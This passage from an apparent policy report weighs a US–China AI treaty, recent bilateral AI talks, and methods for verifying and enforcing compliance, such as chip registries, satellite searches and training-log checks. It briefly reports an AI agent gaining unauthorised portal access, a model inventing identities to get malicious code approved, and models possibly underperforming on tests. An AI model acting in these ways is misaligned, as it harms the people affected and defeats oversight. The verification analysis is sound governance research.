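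Chinese officials and scholars have their own version of the objection. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. If a treaty limited AI development while these controls stayed in place, Beijing could see it as a way to make China's disadvantage permanent, so Chinese negotiators would probably ask for chips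 in return.

The United States and China have also each suspected that calls for restraint serve the other. After prominent figures in the AI industry asked for stricter regulation in September, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese leadership and Chinese state-backed media criticised the warnings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei as fearmongering meant to help the United States. A joint slowdown could not put both countries behind each other, but either government could still refuse one because it believes the other would benefit.

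### Speculative dangers and premature rules

Many people oppose a treaty because they doubt the danger it is meant to prevent. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to absorb AI over decades, as it did electricity, with time to correct mistakes. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks, than restrict AI to prevent a superintelligence that may never exist. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. If he is right, early rules would mainly delay or prevent new medicines, products and scientific discoveries.

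Treaty rules are also hard to update. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals in 2019, more than two decades after it took effect and over a year after attackers used an unlisted nerve agent in England. AI changes much faster than chemistry. The Maryland proposal would let members add regulations as the technology develops, but adding rules doesn't remove the ones that turn out to be useless.

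The slowness of treaties is also an argument for starting early. Diplomats spent most of the 1980s negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments signed it in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. If governments wait for a disaster before negotiating on AI, they may go without common rules for a decade afterwards.

The danger is less speculative than it was when the Maryland researchers first asked about a treaty. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The same article describes an Anthropic model that invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than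 they are. In both incidents AI systems acted without permission, but the scale was small and the harm fell far short of human extinction. Wang's statement is a prediction.

Even some who want limits concede that the evidence is thin. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. He wants researchers to develop them before a catastrophe happens. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer light rules to restrictive ones. If the danger turns out to be small, a duty to report incidents will have wasted some staff time, whereas a ban on large training runs will have delayed progress by years.

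### Power for the agency and the leading firms

An agency strong enough to control dangerous AI might be dangerous too. Its staff would know the security weaknesses of every leading developer, and governments could press it to be lenient with their own companies or to treat unwelcome political content as a safety problem. In an article opposing an international AI agency, the Reason Foundation warned that such an agency would threaten free speech and politicise AI.

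Others worry more about companies gaining too much power. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta had an interest too, since it gave its models away and strict rules might have stopped it. But LeCun's economic argument is sound. Audits costing $20 million per project would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 40% to that of a $50 million one. That might deter new competitors while barely affecting companies that already spend billions.

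A threshold like those in OpenAI's proposal and the MIRI draft can spare small developers most of this burden. A company growing towards the threshold still faces the problem, so fees would have to rise with a project's size to keep the threshold from becoming a barrier.

The Maryland proposal would limit what the agency could do by separating the power to make rules from the power to inspect. The MIRI draft is more open to the objection about concentrated power, because it gives the United States and China a veto over the whole system and lets inspectors approve research methods. Its supporters would say that a handful of companies and two governments already hold most of the power over AI, with less outside supervision than a treaty would bring. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks power is not concentrated now, but it does little to show that adding another powerful body would help.

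### What Washington and Beijing want

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had endorsed a treaty like the one in the Maryland survey. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

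Trump told Fox News after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

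These statements may conflict, but they are compatible if Trump objects mainly to international bodies and costly rules and will accept modest arrangements that he personally negotiates with Xi. In that case, he would reject an inspection agency with many members but might accept a short bilateral agreement on safety.

China's government is friendlier to global institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. But in September 2026 the Chinese leadership joined Trump in criticising deliberate restrictions on AI development, before both sides softened their language. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. It contains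 no proposal for binding limits or inspections.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and China's leader agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By 24 September, officials had held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the countries' first AI dialogue. It was the first of Trump's presidency, but under Joe Biden, American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

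The governments made the arrangement regular during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing published nearly the same text, but with "AI" in place of "SI" throughout. The dialogue therefore covers AI in general, and its American name does not mean the two governments have begun to negotiate over smarter-than-human systems.

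Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, Washington might warn Beijing at once, or it might decide that a break-in by a private company's software was not an incident between governments.

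In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Exchanging practices means explaining how one tests models in general, with no obligation to test a particular model, reveal the results or delay a release.

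These appear to be political commitments, which governments expect each other to keep but which are not binding under international law. They commit the two governments to meet and to set up a means of communication. Neither the American nor the Chinese text provides for a penalty if one side stops answering.

### Human control of military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke only of human control over AI in general. Bessent's description is therefore the main evidence of what the two men agreed.

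He also described the understanding in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as requiring that no "major military operation" begin without a human being involved. Under the narrower version, a general who approved an operation might satisfy the rule even if drones then chose every target. The American side has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each attack, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

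Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but both countries' militaries are also trying to act faster with AI. In September, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Liao told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions. If people have only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, they may have little control over the decision even though they are involved in it.

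### How this cooperation compares with the treaty in the survey

| | Treaty in the Maryland survey | Dialogue and incident channel | Military understanding, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Large-scale AI must have a reliable shutdown, protection from hacking and misuse, and no major unintended harm | None; officials exchange views and expect to exchange testing practices | Humans take part in decisions on major military action |
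| Disclosure | Members must disclose information about their programs | Alerts about serious incidents, which neither side has defined | None announced |
| Inspection | An international agency inspects national projects | None | None announced |
| Membership | Open to many countries, with pressure on those outside | United States and China | United States and China |

The existing cooperation includes the two most important members but almost none of the other treaty features that voters read about. The incident channel comes closest to the treaty's duty of disclosure, but a government would use it after something had gone wrong, while inspectors would look for problems beforehand. The military understanding is closer to the separate weapons treaty in the Maryland surveys, but weaker, because it would apparently allow weapons to fire without a human decision during an operation that a human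 had approved.

The Maryland researchers did not ask respondents to choose between the treaty and this narrower cooperation, so support for the treaty in the survey does not show whether voters would be satisfied with the cooperation or reject it.

### A first step or a substitute

Optimists see the talks as the usual beginning of arms control. In May, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for US–China cooperation on AI promising and said the Beijing summit had helped make the discussion more pragmatic. Scher and colleagues' staged scenario also starts with such modest steps. Officials who have exchanged testing methods may find it easier to agree on a common test, and a government that has reported one incident honestly may be more credible when it reports the next.

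The Cold War hotline only partly supports this view. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to create it, and less than seven weeks later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but they had been negotiating over nuclear testing since 1958. The hotline agreement also specified the cables, radio circuits and equipment each side would provide, while the public knows very little about how the AI channel would operate.

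Sceptics can point to how little came of earlier contacts. The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so a channel may fail in the kind of crisis it was meant for. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, specialists likewise saw only uncertain promise in the consultation channels that the two governments announced in May.

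Limited cooperation could also make a treaty less likely. Leaders who can announce a dialogue after every summit have less need to negotiate a deal that requires major concessions, and each government can keep racing while it points to the talks as proof that it is acting responsibly. Trade disputes could interrupt even limited cooperation. The Shenzhen summit produced no major breakthrough, and more tension is likely before the two countries' trade truce reaches its deadline in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

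So far the evidence fits both readings, because officials would begin by talking whether they were preparing for a treaty or avoiding one. A written definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or an exchange of test results for particular models would suggest that they were preparing for one. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. If the two leaders publish terms for the joint guardrails there, the case that the talks are a first step toward a treaty will be stronger. Another promise to keep talking would weaken that case only slightly, since the chemical weapons negotiators needed more than a decade.

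## Whether compliance could be verified

Most Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement on AI, so a treaty would depend heavily on its members being able to check on one another. Inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are, what those chips are computing, and whether a finished model has the properties the treaty requires. They could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. Checking the computations would take years more engineering, and no existing test can show that a very capable model will do no major harm.

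*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the problem in roughly this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system is only as good as its weakest part, because a cheating government will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors had a 95% chance of finding a secret data centre, a 90% chance of spotting an undeclared training run in a known one, and a 30% chance of noticing that a model broke the safety rules, a cheating government would break the safety rules and have about a 30% chance of being caught.

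### What the surveyed treaty would ask of inspectors

The Maryland treaty's three requirements (reliable shutdown, protection from hacking and misuse, and no major unintended harm) concern a finished system and the organisation that runs it. Inspectors could use chip counts to identify which developers to visit, but a developer could declare all its chips and training runs and still operate an unsafe program. A limit on training compute, like the one in MIRI's draft, is easier to check because inspectors only have to locate the chips and add up the computation done on them.

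Shutdown is the easiest of the three requirements to test. Inspectors can ask the operators to switch a system off and check whether every known copy stops. They would also have to be sure that nobody was running another copy elsewhere, which is hard because a finished model is a file that can be copied. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep that file inside one closely monitored data centre.

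Specialists can test a system's protection from hacking by attacking it with its owner's permission, as many companies already pay them to do. If they fail, it shows only that those attackers could not break in during the time they had. Baker and colleagues mostly leave the general cybersecurity of AI companies outside the scope of their methods.

The rule against major unintended harm is the hardest to check, because the harm would come later and may depend on how millions of people use the system. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as major harm and which measurements predict it. According to Baker and colleagues, turning aims like this into precise technical rules is an unsolved problem.

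The separate treaty on autonomous weapons would be even harder to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on AI weapons as barely verifiable today and only partly verifiable after five years of serious effort, because the weapons are mobile and armies guard their secrets.

### How large a secret project would have to be

Suppose a treaty requires inspection of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a government secretly starts one that lasts 100 days. On chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, it would need

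10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At 1.4 kW each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 MW.

These inputs are reasonable for Nvidia's H100. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the chip's peak speed as 10^15 FLOP per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of the peak. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kW per chip, which would lower the total to 29 MW. But Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw up to 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip before cooling, so 1.4 kW is a fair upper figure. Newer chips are faster, so a project using them would need fewer.

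A secret project would also need fewer chips as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year. The table shows the effect over two years at that rate and at a harsher assumed rate of sixfold a year.

| | Compute needed | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| In two years, falling threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
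| In two years, falling sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW |

Someone violating the treaty could use even fewer chips by training for longer, since a 300-day run needs only a third as many as a 100-day run.

A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would still cover the largest new models in two years, but would no longer cover the capability that led governments to choose it. To keep covering it, they would have to lower the threshold about ninefold or 36-fold, which would bring many more developers under inspection. Baker and colleagues think that no agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think inspectors should watch the most advanced systems while governments use the time to prepare defences before others can build equivalent systems.

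### The methods side by side

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, grouped by whose cooperation each one needs. A country can use satellites and informants by itself, but it needs the host country's consent for inspections and the manufacturers' help to put tracking features in chips. The ratings below are based mainly on this work, along with work by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues.

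| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Available today? | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply-chain records | Who owns new chips and where they went | Untracked older chips; what any chip is computing | Trade records exist, but no global registry | Low |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Large data centres | Small or hidden sites; what the chips are computing | Yes, for large sites | Low |
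| On-site inspection | The chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites; most of what the chips are computing | Yes, with the host's consent | High |
| Signed logs and partial re-running | Whether a declared training run happened as described | Undeclared runs; some forged logs | Only in early trials | High unless secrecy tools work |
| Security features on chips | A chip's location or activity | Older chips; chips whose security someone has broken | Partly, but unproven against hostile states | Low to moderate |
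| Model evaluations | Some dangerous abilities and failures | Hidden abilities; rare failures | Yes, but with unreliable results | High |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any violation | Small, loyal teams | Yes | Moderate |

### Tracking chips from the factory

A registry would list each AI chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would report every sale or move. A registry is practical for new chips because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies supply the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could compare a factory's output with the registry. Customs officials could look for countries importing far more chips than their declared data centres need.

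Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Public sources link 15.7 million of these to an owner, but the large data centres in Epoch's catalogue house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unexplained, enough for more than 30 projects of 29,000 chips each. Many of these chips probably belong to small companies doing legal work, but a new treaty would start with this gap in its records.

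Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. A chip registry would cover small sites as well as large ones.

### Searching by satellite and through power records

Large data centres are conspicuous because of their cooling equipment. A site drawing around 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, has cooling towers or large water chillers beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

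In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers, but the test did not include governments trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would remain possible, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

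The 29,000-chip project is therefore large enough for satellites to find if nobody disguises it. The same capability would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about a year if compute needs fell threefold a year, or after seven months if they fell sixfold. Detection depends just as much on the threshold for a ban, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. That is equivalent to about 290 to 290,000 chips running for 100 days. Satellites could help enforce the highest limit but would be nearly useless for the lowest.

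Electricity records can narrow the search for violations because AI data centres, unlike offices, draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. An unexplained load is therefore a reason to visit a site, not proof of a violation.

### Inspecting data centres

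Inspectors at a declared data centre would match the chips' serial numbers against the registry, then use seals or cameras to confirm that none had been removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive. Nuclear arms treaties are good precedents. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, and the earlier START I provided for continuous monitoring at some sites.

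Governments could use video to reduce the number of inspection visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection as relatively established and intrusive only while inspectors set it up.

Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips, in person or on camera, whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Electricity meters are too imprecise to show the difference. If a 500 MW data centre's power use matched its declared work to within 10%, the 50 MW margin of error could still hide a prohibited 40 MW project.

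### Checking what the chips have computed

Shavit proposed a way to check training runs by inspecting only a random sample of chips:

1. At random moments, software in each chip copies the part of a model in the chip's memory and records its hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file would almost certainly change the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file.
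2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer produces a transcript that explains each hash, and the inspectors re-run parts of the training to see whether they get nearly the same result.
5. If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors check whether the run broke any rules.

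Suppose each chip records a hash every ten days on average, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days of its end. Shavit's formula then simplifies to

inspections per year ≈ 365 × ln 10 × C / (0.95 × D),

where C is the number of chips in the world and D is the number of chip-days the run takes at peak speed. The 0.95 is the chance that a chip has recorded at least one hash in 30 days.

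With 20.2 million chips as fast as the H100 and a run of 10^26 FLOP, D is 1.16 million and inspectors would have to check about 15,400 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so about 15 inspectors could do the work. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, after two years they would have to check 139,000 chips a year, which would take 139 inspectors. If it fell sixfold each year, the work would take 556 inspectors after two years, about twice the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

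The number of inspectors is therefore not a serious obstacle, at least at first. But Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold, so catching a run earlier would take more inspections. The calculation also assumes that inspectors know about every chip and that every chip keeps the logs, which today's chips do not do.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combined quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs, and reported that this took little extra work from the developer and few resources from the checker. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while leading models are far larger. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that other researchers have forged logs that pass an earlier form of the check and take fewer resources to produce than honest training does. A government could put more money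 and skill into forgery than most dishonest scientists could.

Digital signatures make forgery harder but do not prevent it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that list a model's training data, code, settings and chip type and tie them to the exact file in use. A valid signature shows who made these claims and that nobody has altered them since, but the signer may have lied, so inspectors would still need to re-run some of the training.

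Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of each data centre's chip time, which can be difficult even when the operator is honest. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10^25 FLOP in theory might use 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors cannot confirm the repetition, they cannot tell whether the other 5 × 10^24 FLOP went to a secret project.

Rules on research would be harder to check than rules on training. A developer might test prohibited methods on a few undeclared chips and use a monitored data centre only for the final large run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes that inspectors review declared training runs for new methods.

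### Building checks into the chips

A chip can help show where it is by replying to a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The check reveals only a rough location, and no inspector has to enter the building. It fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then reply in its place.

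Other features can help show what a chip is doing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Several leading AI chips already have versions of both. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a trial of private safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

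Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to break the present versions. A government could also keep a chip in a laboratory for months and attack it physically, which Nvidia did not design its version to withstand. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards with a simpler feature, software that slowed the cards down when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and by the following year miners had got round it.

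A less ambitious approach would limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart, for example, describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. Such a group could still run models for customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and equipment without reading any code.

### Testing finished models

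Inspectors would first have to know that they were testing the right model. They could compare a hash of the tested file with a hash of the one in use. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this problem nearly solved in theory, but expected a secure version of this check to take one to four years to develop.

It is much harder to tell whether the tests bring out everything a model can do. A low score on a test of hacking skill may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers gave it poor instructions. The developer might also have trained the model to underperform, or a sufficiently capable model might underperform on its own. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed the full abilities of a very advanced AI.

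Rare failures present a separate difficulty. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that 1,000 tests would reveal it is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 0.095, or about 10%.

If a system made a mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, inspectors would need to run around 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The same system would make about 100 mistakes a day if customers gave it a million tasks daily. The tests would help only if they resembled the tasks that customers actually set.

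Tests are useful to inspectors because failing one is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but passing doesn't prove that a model is safe. Negotiators could make the surveyed treaty easier to verify by requiring developers to pass specified tests instead of promising no major unintended harm. The treaty would then guarantee less than its description suggested to voters.

### Asking the people who work there

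Employees may know about violations that no instrument can detect. Inspectors could interview them in private, and governments could protect and reward those who report cheating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after helping to expose Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

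Violating the treaty is riskier with a larger project, because more employees could report it. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With 20 employees it would be 18%. In practice their decisions are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. Interviews with employees and rewards for reporting would therefore probably work better in the United States than in China. National intelligence agencies could partly compensate for this, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they got their information.

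Combining verification methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation have an 87.5% chance together. If the same trick defeats all three, using them together is no better than using one. Baker and colleagues therefore want the separate layers of checks to rely on different equipment and people.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

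Inspectors need the code, data and finished model to check a training run thoroughly, but these are what a rival would most like to steal. Harack and colleagues also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover some of it.

One proposal is to have computers check the developer's secret data and show inspectors only the results. Approved equipment would record hashes of the data as the developer's chips processed it. The developer would later send encrypted copies of the original data to a neutral data centre that both governments had jointly built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the hashes, run the agreed tests, and release an answer such as "pass" or "fail". A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, while 100 pass-or-fail answers reveal at most 100 bits,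 so nobody could reconstruct the model from the answers.

The hashes could come from confidential computing on the chips or from separate devices attached to the network. Rivals might find the separate devices easier to trust because they could use older technology that both sides can check or manufacture together. Nobody can examine the whole structure of the most advanced chips without destroying them. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install the separate devices in as little as several months, but leave open how difficult and expensive large-scale use would be.

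Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data, might eventually do the same job without a neutral data centre. A developer could in principle prove that it trained a model on permitted data without showing anyone the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early prototypes for AI training, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that current proof systems are still too resource-intensive for routine use on large models.

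Harack (2026) later argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. A neutral data centre of this kind is plausible, but rival governments do not appear to have built one. It would also be an unusually attractive target for spies, since it would hold copies of the most valuable models from both countries. American companies would care a great deal about whether it could keep out a hostile intelligence service.

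The design only partly addresses the sovereignty argument that most Maryland voters found convincing. Foreign inspectors would see much less of a company's work, but they would still have to enter its buildings to check the equipment.

### What nuclear and biological treaties suggest

Under the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, governments first declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras and test for traces of undeclared work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of these tools for lessons about AI. Declared inventories, seals and cameras would suit AI chips quite well.

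Other parts of the nuclear system would be harder to copy. The IAEA bases its checks on the approximate amount of material needed for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. That amount stays much the same, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Enriching uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, whereas computing leaves no comparable residue.

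Nuclear inspectors have also had trouble finding undeclared sites. During the 1980s Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared facilities, and inspectors discovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA adopted a protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those governments have managed with nuclear weapons. He recommends starting early with an incomplete system whose powers governments can expand quickly when they have the will. The IAEA's history supports this advice, though Iraq had years to exploit the gaps in the agency's system.

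The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspections. Members are supposed to exchange information every year, and can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

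Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. Opponents of an AI treaty could make similar arguments.

Large-scale AI is currently easier to monitor than biological weapons research, because a secret weapons laboratory can be small, while a leading AI developer needs tens of thousands of traceable chips. This advantage will shrink if the compute needed for dangerous AI keeps falling.

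### How soon a workable system could exist

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that governments could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their more detailed comparison assumes five years of work. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, and that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure device for existing chips in less than two years. They think most other methods would need years of research. Baker and colleagues give no date, but warn that cheats could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

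These estimates date from 2024 and 2025 and depend on governments paying for the work. The three groups disagree less than their estimates suggest. All think verification is feasible in principle, and none claims that a complete system exists. Their disagreement over whether one would be ready in time is harder to resolve. If compute needs fell threefold a year, the capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 120 in five years. A system completed then could still be used to monitor the newest and largest projects, but it could not reliably stop others from reaching today's level.

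An agreement to pause AI would face a similar deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the world's stock of compute keeps growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the level at which AI development was frozen. In the paper's example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if they also do matching, verified safety research, and to 31.8 if the cost of monitoring halves. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why a pause would need reliable monitoring from the beginning.

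Researchers could settle much of the dispute by experiment. In one trial, a team would set up clusters of 100 to 30,000 chips in consenting countries, and another team would try to find them. If the searchers found 29 out of 29 clusters of a given size, they could be 95% confident that their detection rate for similar clusters was above 90%. The trial should also count false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so a 1% false-alarm rate could produce up to 13 wrongful accusations in each round of checks.

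A second trial would test re-running training logs. A developer would carry out a series of large runs, some of them secretly different from their records, and inspectors would try to identify those. A third trial, the most important for the treaty in the Maryland survey, would give inspectors some models with planted dangerous behaviour and some harmless ones, and measure how often they could tell them apart.

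Some of this work could begin without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using checks on exported chips to test tools for later agreements, and the United States already has a reason to find out where its chips go. American and Chinese teams could also jointly test a neutral data centre using an outdated model, so neither side would lose much if the other stole it.

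## Whether a treaty could be enforced

The voters who judged the treaty on large-scale AI in 2024 read almost nothing about what would happen if a country broke it. They read that the international agency would "help fix any problems that arise" and that countries outside the treaty "would be pressured" to disclose information and accept inspections (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). The researchers did not mention sanctions or force in the questionnaire, or ask about either. In the section on autonomous weapons, voters read that a UN agency would enforce the ban, but not how.

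Help with repairs is a suitable response to an honest mistake, such as a shutdown system that fails its test. But a government that hides a training run from inspectors needs an incentive to stop. The 77% in favour is therefore weak evidence that Americans would accept the burden of providing that incentive.

### From a finding to a penalty

Negotiators could choose from roughly six responses to a breach. Most would cost the enforcing countries something.

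| Response | Who decides | Who can block it | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
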